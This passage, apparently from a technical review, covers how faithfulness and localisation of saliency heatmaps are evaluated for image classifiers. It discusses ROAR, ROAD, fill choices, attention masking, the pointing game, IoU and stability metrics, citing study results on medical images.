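Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains a network on altered images before testing it on others like them. The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The tester then repeats this for larger shares, up to 90%. An explainer does well if accuracy falls steeply, because the pixels it ranked highest must then have held information that the rest of the image lacks.

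Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on generated data where they knew which features mattered. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the test used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

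In ROAR tests on three collections of photographs, common explainers such as plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random order of pixels, although they had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

ROAR's drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose a skin classifier relies on rulers and a heatmap correctly marks them. After the tester covers the rulers and retrains, the new network can learn from the lesions instead and stay accurate. ROAR would then score the heatmap poorly even though it was right about the original classifier. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an explainer finds the key features of a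 dataset. Singh and colleagues add that ROAR cannot assess a single explanation, and that later variants that fine-tune the model instead of retraining it still alter it. These are serious limitations for an audit, which concerns the model the vendor ships. ROAR also requires the training data, which a client rarely has.

### The leak through the mask's shape

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from which pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the tester covers the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network can then classify images by the position of the covered area. Its accuracy doesn't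 fall, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show only which pixels were removed. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that is hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

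missing pixel = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The tester replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights that add up to 1. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations for these averages depend on one another, so a computer solves them together. The tester then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages. ROAD (remove and debias) fills in pixels this way without retraining the network.

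Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed colour as the fill and 0.58 with the new fill. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Testing one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. The increase from 0.01 to 0.58 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two orders of removal can favour different heatmaps for legitimate reasons, as deletion and insertion do. Rong and colleagues also say that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

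ROAD scores still depend on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps with a standard filter that had no access to the model or the image, so it could not add information about the model. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. This is probably because scattered missing pixels leave neighbours that carry much the same information, while a solid missing block does not. With half of each bird photograph removed, retrained networks were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle.

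Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR result doesn't by itself show that a heatmap carries more information about the model. The improvement from blurring can still be real, since averaging out the noise in a gradient map may make it rank regions more accurately, even though averaging discards information. But a smooth heatmap also has an advantage over a speckled one that is unrelated to the model, so an auditor comparing Grad-CAM with plain gradients should also compare both with random blocks of similar size.

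### Blurred and generated fills

Even if no altered image were strange, the choice of fill would still matter, because it sets the value each pixel is compared with. Suppose a model multiplies two pixel values by 2 and 1 and adds the results, and the pixels in an image are 0.6 and 1. Replacing the first pixel with black (0) lowers the model's output by 1.2, and replacing the second lowers it by 1. With mid-grey (0.5), the drops are 0.2 and 0.5. The first pixel therefore matters more under black fill, but the ranking reverses under grey, and each ranking is correct for its own fill.

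Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, RISE and integrated gradients with a black baseline achieve the best possible deletion area when the fill is zero. A tester who chooses black fill therefore favours these two methods. The fill also affects rankings on real networks, which are not linear. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explainers on ResNet-50 with 11 fills, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and local averages, and the deletion ranking changed considerably from one fill to another.

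The ranking on insertion was more stable, but for a bad reason: about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still far from the training data. About 80% of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion mainly rewards heatmaps that quickly make the image look normal to the network. Ranking by the insertion area minus the deletion area did not help, since that ranking also changed with the fill.

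They also found that the more information a fill removed, the further it moved the image from the training data. They proposed filling with an artificial image that brings the network's last internal layer to zero, so that it gives the network no evidence for any class. This fill did better on this trade-off than the others, but the tester needs access to the model's internals to compute it and must compute a new one for each model.

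Blur is at the mild end of this trade-off because it looks natural but can leave evidence in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found a similar weakness in filling each segment of an image with its own average colour, which hides less from a model than using one colour throughout, especially when the segments are small. The effect of blur also varies between models. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies diseases of crop leaves, two explainers had insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925, and a random order reached 0.902. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM had an insertion area of 0.888, against 0.605 for a random order. A blurred leaf may keep the colours that indicate disease, while a blurred hand loses the outline of the fingers. Without the random order for comparison, the leaf classifier's heatmaps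 would have looked better than the sign language model's. Blur can also change which model appears to have the most faithful heatmaps, as it did in the wafer inspection audit in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*.

Other fills try to match the picture more closely. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used simple inpainting, which continues the surroundings into the gap, and *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes noise to suit each image. Generative models can paint a convincing replacement. Picard and colleagues explain the danger of this with a well-known example, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The generator paints snow whether the tester removes the snow or the dog, and replacing the dog with snow adds to the evidence. A generator could likewise complete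 a half-covered ruler in a skin photograph.

A realistic fill can also add its own evidence. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), replacing the background of photographs with the average colour changed a vision transformer's evidence about the object's parts by 2.6%, compared with 14.3% when the replacement was the background of another photograph.

### Attention masking

A vision transformer allows the tester to reject the first premise of the objection. The tester can exclude some of the patches from the computation without putting anything in their place. *Cloak* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the technique to hide a robot's gripper from the model controlling it, gives the formula:

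attention = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d + A)·V, with A(i, j) = −∞ if patch j is masked and 0 otherwise

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the tokens, and d is the length of each token's entry in Q and K. Without A, this is a transformer's ordinary weighted averaging. Adding −∞ makes the weight of the masked patch exactly zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. If a token draws on three patches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the others. The tester has to apply the mask in every layer, or information from the masked patch would reach the output through other tokens.

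Jain and colleagues achieved the same effect by dropping the tokens altogether. Their vision transformer often kept its original answer after losing large parts of the image, and when the answer changed, the new one was usually still related to the picture. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest for this model changed its answers much more often than removing random ones, so the test could again distinguish a real explanation from a random one. They also retrained the transformer on images with half the patches missing, and its behaviour hardly changed, which is good evidence that missing patches were not especially unfamiliar to it. The equivalent retraining changed ResNet-50's behaviour a great deal.

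The technique doesn't work on convolutional networks, and it can remove only whole patches. It also requires intervening inside the model, so an auditor who can only submit images must use a fill instead. Some researchers with that access still use a fill. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, evaluates explainers for vision transformers by setting patches to zero.

### Four ways of removing patches from breast scans

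Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with three ways of filling in removed pixels on a medical task in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They used 1,022 MRI samples, split by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Each sample shows a single breast and is labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The model is a research system that processes each scan as a stack of two-dimensional slices. A vision transformer extracts features from the slices, and a second transformer combines them.

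The study covers seven explainers. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the attention weights. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with the gradients of a class score. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. The study replaced removed pixels with one of three fills: black, white or the lowest intensity in each image. Black and white were ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of the test images.

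The table shows deletion areas for the five explainers that use class gradients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) | 0.476 (0.438–0.514) | 0.409 (0.383–0.435) | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) | 0.323 (0.304–0.342) | 0.332 (0.314–0.350) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) |
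| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 (0.340–0.353) | 0.327 (0.311–0.342) | 0.342 (0.327–0.357) | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 (0.346–0.358) | 0.377 (0.362–0.391) | 0.373 (0.358–0.389) | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.355 (0.347–0.362) | 0.376 (0.361–0.392) | 0.369 (0.353–0.385) | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 (0.351–0.366) | 0.388 (0.366–0.410) | 0.383 (0.362–0.403) | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) |

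With black fill, Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than a random order, and the intervals overlap. With attention masking, the difference is 0.176 and the intervals are far apart. Nearly all of the change is in the random row. Black patches sharply lowered the score wherever the tester put them. The areas in the black column are also all close to one third, the average over three classes that a model would get by giving the same answer to every scan.

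Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking as the most principled method and the one that separates the explainers best. In their results, a fixed fill can also work. Filling with the image minimum separates Grad-CAM from a random order by 0.153, almost as much as attention masking does, so black fill may fail because its value is extreme. Better separation also doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, because nobody knows which parts of these scans the model used.

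The paper also reports that the ranking of the explainers depends on how the tester removes patches. The two best explainers change places, but their intervals overlap in every column, so the data don't show which is better. Under attention masking, the gap between these two and the other three is much clearer.

The model was only moderately accurate (0.57 over the three classes) and found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the tests, since an explanation can be faithful to a poor model, but they accept that a stronger model might produce a different ranking. A study of one task, one type of model and 116 test samples is good evidence that the method of removal can decide the outcome, but it can't show which explainer is best for medical images in general.

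### Heatmaps for one class and for no particular class

The study also found that deletion gives Grad-CAM an advantage over attention rollout. Deletion tracks the score of one class, and Grad-CAM can mark the evidence for that class and leave out the rest. Attention rollout can't do this because its heatmaps aren't specific to a class.

To compare the two types on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based explainers by averaging the heatmaps for the three classes. They used the absolute size of the gradients, so that evidence for a class and evidence against it both counted. These are the deletion areas under attention masking:

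| Explainer | For one class | For no particular class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) | 0.475 (0.445–0.504) |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) | 0.409 (0.392–0.425) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) | 0.403 (0.386–0.420) |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) | 0.421 (0.400–0.443) |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.445 (0.413–0.476) | 0.444 (0.413–0.475) |
| Attention rollout | none | 0.413 (0.392–0.433) |
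| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 (0.390–0.425) |

(The paper prints two different values for class-specific GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445.)

Compared directly, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and attention rollout 0.413, where lower is better. When both heatmaps are class-agnostic, attention rollout leads with 0.413 to Grad-CAM's 0.475, and Grad-CAM's interval overlaps with that of a random order. Part of Grad-CAM's lead in the direct comparison therefore seems to come from being given the class that the test will track. The averaging used to make Grad-CAM class-agnostic may also have damaged it, since it normally discards negative values, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that this is the best way to make it class-agnostic. The reversal shows that the first comparison was unfair, but it doesn't show that attention rollout is the better explainer.

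A deletion test that tracks only the malignancy score suits a product whose heatmap is captioned "evidence for malignancy". If the caption is the broader "areas that influenced the result", the tester would have to track the scores of all three classes, because a region might help the model tell a benign lesion from healthy tissue while barely affecting the malignancy score.

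## Agreement with the regions people mark

Localisation metrics compare a heatmap with a region that a person has marked, such as a box around a dog or a radiologist's outline of a tumour. The tester doesn't alter the image, so doesn't have to choose a fill. But these metrics measure plausibility, and they don't directly measure what the model uses. All the evidence here comes from research models, not products. Two of the models were trained on handwritten digits with an artificial coloured square added.

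### The peak, the mass and the overlap

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's highest point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, counted a hit if this point fell on a marked object of the right class, and a miss if it did not:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses), calculated for each class and averaged over the classes

The test allowed a margin of 15 pixels because some heatmaps were only seven cells across. The tester chooses which class to explain, so the result doesn't depend on whether the classifier named the object correctly. A heatmap can also score a hit while most of its colour lies outside the marked region. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) therefore uses a stricter version, which counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss.

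The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), is the share of the heatmap's total value, or mass, that lies inside the marked region M:

mass share = Σ φ(j) for j in M / Σ φ(j) over the whole image

On 500 ImageNet photographs, the share of the heatmap's total value inside the marked region was 63.7% for Score-CAM, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE. The test left out photographs in which the object filled more than half the frame. The share depends on how the software scales the heatmap. If four patches have the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the person marked the first, the share is 40%. Many programs stretch heatmap values to run from 0 to 1 before displaying them, which raises the share in this example to 50%.

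A heatmap with the same value everywhere has a mass share equal to the fraction of the image that M covers. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, divide by that fraction to get the lift:

lift = mass share / (area of M / area of image)

A uniform heatmap has a lift of 1.

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions, so the tester first has to choose a threshold and keep only the part of the heatmap above it. If H is that part,

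IoU = area of (H and M together) / area covered by H or M or both

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Medical papers often report the Dice coefficient instead, which equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) and is therefore higher for any partial overlap.

### How object size and threshold change the result

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection and on brain scans with outlined tumours, using a similar network for each.

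| Grad-CAM | Photographs | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of image marked | 44.4% | 3.3% |
| Pointing game | 89.0% | 19.9% |
| Mass share (median) | 71.2% | 3.4% |
| Lift (median) | 1.53 | 1.65 |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | 37.8% | 11.8% |

The mass share is about 21 times higher on the photographs, but the lift is slightly lower, so most of the difference in mass share comes from the size of the objects. Size also limits lift, because its maximum is the image area divided by the marked area. That maximum is about 2.25 for an object filling 44.4% of the picture and about 30 for a tumour filling 3.3%, so the lift of 1.53 on the photographs is much closer to its maximum than the lift of 1.65 on the tumours.

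The pointing game can also fail on small targets for a purely geometric reason. After software enlarges a coarse heatmap, the peak lies at the centre of one of the original cells, and a small lesion may contain no cell centre. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a cell on average in the 8 by 8 grid that Grad-CAM used, and it scored a hit on 1.3% of them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target should cover at least four cells. An auditor can check this before computing any heatmaps, since four cells are about 2% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid and about 8% on a 7 by 7 grid.

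Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking by IoU. On the brain scans, with the threshold at 0.3 of the maximum, HiResCAM scored 12.2% and LayerCAM, which weights each cell of a feature map separately, scored 8.0%. At 0.7, HiResCAM scored 11.1% and LayerCAM 15.9%. The paper's own method ranked first of ten at 0.3 and 0.5 but eighth at 0.7. A low threshold also limits IoU by enlarging the highlighted region. If that region is about six times the size of the marked one, IoU can't exceed about 0.17, however well the heatmap is centred.

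### A spot in the middle of the picture

People tend to photograph things in the centre of the frame, so a heatmap that contains no information about the model can still score well. Zhang and colleagues pointed at the middle of every PASCAL VOC photograph and scored 69.5%, higher than layer-wise relevance propagation on one network (68.1%). A heatmap with a blurred spot at the centre of each image would get the same score because its peak is in the same place. The score fell to 42.6% on images with small objects and at least one other class present. On COCO, whose photographs often show several kinds of object, pointing at the centre scored 27.7%.

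Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, used more demanding controls. The study drew a box around each heatmap's highlighted area and compared it with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or centred in the image. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the best control on only two to four of seven findings in one collection of chest X-rays, and on two of eight in another. Radiologists beat it on four to seven, so it is not impossibly strict. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box passed the overlap test every time. A vendor who reports a high hit rate for heart conditions should therefore also report the hit rate of a centre spot, just as a deletion result should be reported alongside the result of deleting in random order.

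### Versions for object detectors

An object detector returns a box and a class for each object it finds, so one image can have several outputs to explain. *G-CAME* (2023) first matches the detector's boxes to the boxes people marked, then makes a heatmap for each matched box and checks whether its peak lies inside the marked box. Objects that the detector missed have no matching box, so the test excludes them.

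*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared three explainers on two detectors and two image datasets. The table shows the results for the Faster R-CNN detector on COCO. The last column is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better in every column.

| Explainer | Pointing game | Mass share | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-CAME | 96.1% | 70.1% | 0.549 |
| D-CLOSE | 88.5% | 36.1% | 0.863 |
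| D-RISE | 84.1% | 20.7% | 0.715 |

G-CAME had the best localisation and the worst faithfulness in all four combinations of detector and collection. It multiplies the heatmap by a smooth bump over the detected object, which may explain both results because this suppresses everything further away, including any background the detector relied on. This problem is worse for detectors than for classifiers, since a heatmap that merely redrew the predicted box would score very well on localisation.

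### Plausible but unfaithful, and the reverse

In the four-patch image, both heatmaps peak on the lesion, so both count as hits. Both put 40% of their mass on a patch that covers 25% of the image, a lift of 1.6. Localisation metrics can't distinguish the two heatmaps, although the heatmaps differed on all ten faithfulness measurements. A hit also doesn't show that the model's score depends on the lesion, because the model still gives 0.9 without it.

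Now suppose the lesion and the ruler swap values in heatmap 1. The model's formula treats these two patches identically, so deletion, insertion and every other faithfulness result stay the same. But the hit becomes a miss, and the lift falls to 1.2. This change comes entirely from the dermatologist's view of what counts as evidence, which the metric is meant to reflect.

Agreement scores penalise a heatmap that correctly shows a model using context outside the marked region. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a median lift of 4.20 for meningiomas, which have sharp edges, but only 1.73 for gliomas, which spread into the surrounding tissue, even though the two covered similar numbers of cells. They suggest that the classifier may use the swelling around a glioma, which lies outside the outline, but they didn't test this by removing the swelling.

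In *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023) applied Grad-CAM to four research systems that detect cancer in mammograms. They compared the heatmaps with 370 lesion outlines drawn by two radiologists, usually one for each of two views of the same breast. The most accurate system had the lowest overlap, with a median Dice coefficient of 4.2%. The highest median, 38.0%, came from a system that detected cancer only slightly better than chance. These figures are at the high end because the researchers set the threshold to maximise the overlap. They conclude that the most accurate system uses large regions of the breast, not only the lesion.

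That may be true, because tissue outside a lesion can carry information about cancer. But the study included no faithfulness test, so Grad-CAM may have misrepresented the system. The median also covers all the outlined lesions, including any that the system failed to detect, and there is no reason to expect a heatmap to highlight a missed tumour. The result is good evidence that overlap and accuracy can diverge, but it does little to explain why.

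A heatmap can also match the regions people mark without reflecting how the model made its decision. LayerCAM had the best pointing-game result of the eight existing explainers on the brain scans, but its heatmaps barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's final classification layer. It seems to have found tumours largely from the structure of the image. Qiu reports a similar trade-off for PACE, which multiplies a heatmap from the classifier by one from a separate network that never saw a disease label and played no part in the diagnosis. PACE improved the overlap with radiologists' boxes in an exploratory comparison, but it was the least faithful of the three methods tested.

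### Averaging over many decisions

*Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) averages localisation results over a whole dataset and reports the average beside accuracy, as a property of the model. Averaging helps show whether misses form a pattern, since any single miss may be an accident. The paper uses the pointing game and Shared Interest, an earlier method that measures the IoU between the thresholded heatmap and the region people marked.

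Their first experiment is a known-answer test. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits and trained two networks. The square's colour always matched the digit in the first network's training images and was random in the second's. Both were at least 98% accurate on test images with matching colours. With random colours, the first network's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 46.1%, which confirms that it relied on the square. Its heatmaps, made from plain gradients, peaked on the digit in 4.8% of images and on the square in 93.7%. For the second network, the figures were 69.9% and 0%.

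The second experiment used photographs of celebrities and a network that predicts whether a person is smiling. The biased training set paired smiling with black hair and not smiling with blond hair, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The marked region was the mouth, and the explainer was Grad-CAM.

| | Trained on biased data | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, biased test set | 93.6% | 91.8% |
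| Accuracy, balanced test set | 66.2% | 92.4% |
| Pointing game, mouth | 0% | 26.3% |
| Shared Interest (IoU), mouth | 0.005 | 0.175 |

Bang and colleagues argue that such averages reveal bias without anyone having to guess the biased feature beforehand, but another of their experiments weakens this claim. They trained three more networks on the balanced data, all 92% to 93% accurate, and measured where the heatmaps peaked. The peak was on the mouth in 84.0% of images for the first network, 0.2% for the second and 39.0% for the third. The second network's heatmaps peaked on the nose in 54.3% of images. An auditor who checked only the mouth would have found nearly the same result for the second network as for the biased one, although the second network's training data had no link between hair and smiling.

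A low average is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. Measuring several regions helps, including suspected shortcuts, as the researchers did with the coloured square. Large regions are uninformative. For example, all three networks scored above 99% on "skin", which covers most of the face.

They also calculated the averages for 195 ImageNet models. The two metrics ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the scores depended heavily on the explainer. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Vision transformers scored lower than convolutional networks with plain gradients, partly because the heatmaps broke up into rectangular patches. An auditor shouldn't compare averages from different explainers, or use these averages to compare a transformer with a convolutional network. Some accurate models had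 low averages and some inaccurate ones had high averages, so neither accuracy nor the average can replace the other.

### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, preprint 2021, journal version 2022) is the best-known comparison with experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two is a more realistic target for saliency methods than a perfect score.

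The study covered seven explainers and used only images in which the model had detected the finding, so that classification errors wouldn't count against the heatmap. Otsu's method automatically set the threshold at the value that best separated high values from low ones. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best. On average, its IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate, and was generally wider for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

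IoU and hit rate sometimes gave conflicting results. One heatmap counted as a hit even though its IoU was only 0.078. For two findings, Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists, but it never had a significantly higher hit rate. The model scored 0.969 at detecting support devices such as tubes and wires (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), yet the heatmap's peak fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the explainer was responsible.

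Later work extends the comparison to other kinds of model. *XBench* (2025) covers seven models that link images with text, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses the radiologists' markings to test multimodal language models. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) repeats the hit-rate test on 520 of the findings. Grad-CAM scored 57.5% on a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer, while the radiologists scored 88.8%.

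Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a diagnosis is more likely to be right when its heatmap is plausible. They trained both models on images from one US hospital and tested them there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. For each heatmap they calculated the lift for the whole chest, which software can outline without a radiologist.

At the training hospital, lift separated the DenseNet's correct positive findings from its false alarms no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance), while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, lift did better than chance (0.618) but still worse than confidence (0.685). An error detector tuned at the training hospital had learned to treat high lift as weak evidence of an error. In Hanoi, high lift went with correct findings, so adding lift made the detector worse there. Much of this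 reversal probably came from differences in which findings the model reported at each hospital.

The study shows that a heatmap on the lungs is poor reassurance that a finding is correct. False alarms also rest on evidence inside the chest, and most of their heatmaps looked as plausible as those of correct findings. The chest is a very large region, though, and the study doesn't show that overlap with the exact lesion would be equally uninformative.

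### Finding the cause of a low overlap

When overlap is low, an auditor should first rule out a target smaller than about four cells, a badly chosen threshold and a wrong label. The main remaining explanations are that the explainer misreported the model, that the model relies on a shortcut, or that the model uses legitimate context that nobody marked.

Removal and isolation can identify the first. In the four-patch image, the full score is 0.9 and the empty score is 0.1. Suppose a heatmap peaks on one of the patches outside the lesion:

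| Peak of the heatmap | Score without that patch | Score with only that patch | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler B | 0.9 | 0.7 | The model can use it |
| Background C | 0.7 | 0.3 | The model uses it |
| Background D | 0.9 | 0.1 | The explainer is wrong |

On real photographs, the auditor needs random patches of the same size for comparison and a fill for the hidden areas that doesn't itself change the score. Removing or isolating one patch at a time can miss features that matter only in combination, so the auditor should also remove and isolate groups of patches.

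These tests can't show whether B and C are shortcuts or legitimate context, because the model's formula contains no information about medicine. A dermatologist has to judge whether the feature could be a sign of disease. The auditor can then test the model on images that break the association between the feature and the diagnosis, such as harmless moles photographed with a ruler and melanomas photographed without one. If accuracy falls sharply, as it did when the coloured squares no longer matched the digits, the model was relying on the association. Good accuracy at a second clinic is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because that clinic may also place rulers beside lesions its doctors already suspect.

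## Stability, compactness and dependence on the trained weights

Some tests of a heatmap require neither hiding patches of the image nor asking a doctor for outlines. A slight change to the image should barely change the heatmap, while scrambling the model's weights should change it a great deal. Compactness metrics are simpler and measure only how the heatmap's values are spread. These tests can expose a worthless heatmap, but a heatmap can pass all of them and still be wrong. The evidence comes from research models rather than products, tested mostly on public image collections.

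### Small changes to the image

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the heatmap that a small change in the image can cause:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the whole heatmap for image x, the double bars denote distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), and r is the largest change to the image that the tester allows. Lower scores are better. The tester cannot try every allowed image, so they draw some at random and report the largest heatmap change found, which may be smaller than the true maximum.

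The local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the image:

Lipschitz estimate = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over the same images

Suppose the patches in the four-patch image can fade, and the lesion has a value of 0.90 and the ruler 0.89. The model uses the larger value, so a gradient heatmap gives 0.6 to the lesion and nothing to the ruler. If the lesion fades to 0.88, the 0.6 moves to the ruler. The image has changed by 0.02 and the heatmap by 0.85, so the Lipschitz estimate, the ratio of the two changes, is 42. If the two values had started closer together, a smaller fade would have caused the same jump, so the ratio has no upper limit. Maximum sensitivity would stay at 0.85. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because the Lipschitz estimate can be unbounded for gradient heatmaps of common networks.

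Both numbers depend on the heatmap's scale. Halving every value in the heatmap halves both numbers, although the coloured overlay would look the same. A tester comparing explainers therefore has to put their heatmaps on a common scale first.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality and compares two pictures block by block. For blocks A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ(A,B), Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give it as

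SSIM = (2μ(A)μ(B) + c₁)/(μ(A)² + μ(B)² + c₁) · (2σ(A,B) + c₂)/(σ(A)² + σ(B)² + c₂)

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical heatmaps score 1, and heatmaps with unrelated patterns score close to 0. If we treat the four-patch image as a single block, heatmaps 1 and 2 have an SSIM of about 0.8, even though they rank the ruler and the background in opposite order. Two heatmaps can therefore have a high SSIM and still differ in the way that matters most to an auditor.

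### When a heatmap ought to change

A stability test assumes that the model relies on the same evidence before and after the image is changed. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a lesion a score of 0.9, and a slight crop cuts off a ruler at the edge. The score stays at 0.9 because the lesion is still there. But removing the lesion now lowers the score to 0.3, although it made no difference before the crop. A faithful heatmap should therefore give the lesion more weight after the crop, and a stability metric would penalise that change.

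Checking that the score hasn't changed is therefore not enough. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 17 explainers and 20 metrics, includes three relative versions of stability, which compare the change in the heatmap with the change in the input, in the model's output or in its internal representation. Only the last might reveal that the model has switched to different evidence while its score stayed the same, and it requires access to the model's internals. An auditor without that access can repeat the removal tests on the altered image to see whether the same patches still matter. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have run stability tests on mammograms, where a small shift can likewise push tissue out of the frame.

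An unstable heatmap is still a warning sign when the model itself is stable. Yeh and colleagues show that if a heatmap is much more sensitive than the model's score, the heatmap's infidelity must be large for some nearby image. But a stable heatmap isn't necessarily faithful, since one that is identical for every image is perfectly stable.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether smoothing, which averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of the image, improves stability at the expense of faithfulness. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing lowered the maximum sensitivity of gradient heatmaps from 1.16 to 0.59, and infidelity fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. But the heatmap with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, was also the least stable, with a maximum sensitivity of 1.33. Klein and colleagues, who used many more metrics, found no substantial gain in either faithfulness or stability from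 smoothing, so the improvement Yeh and colleagues found may not extend far beyond their own measures.

Sarpong and Commey describe the underlying conflict as one between faithfulness at one image and average faithfulness across its neighbours. A smoothed heatmap describes the neighbourhood, which may suit a developer looking for general faults, but a patient's heatmap should describe that patient's photograph.

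### Compactness

A compact heatmap concentrates its values on a few patches. The entropy version first converts the values into shares, with p(j) as the absolute value for patch j divided by the total:

entropy = −Σ p(j) · ln p(j)

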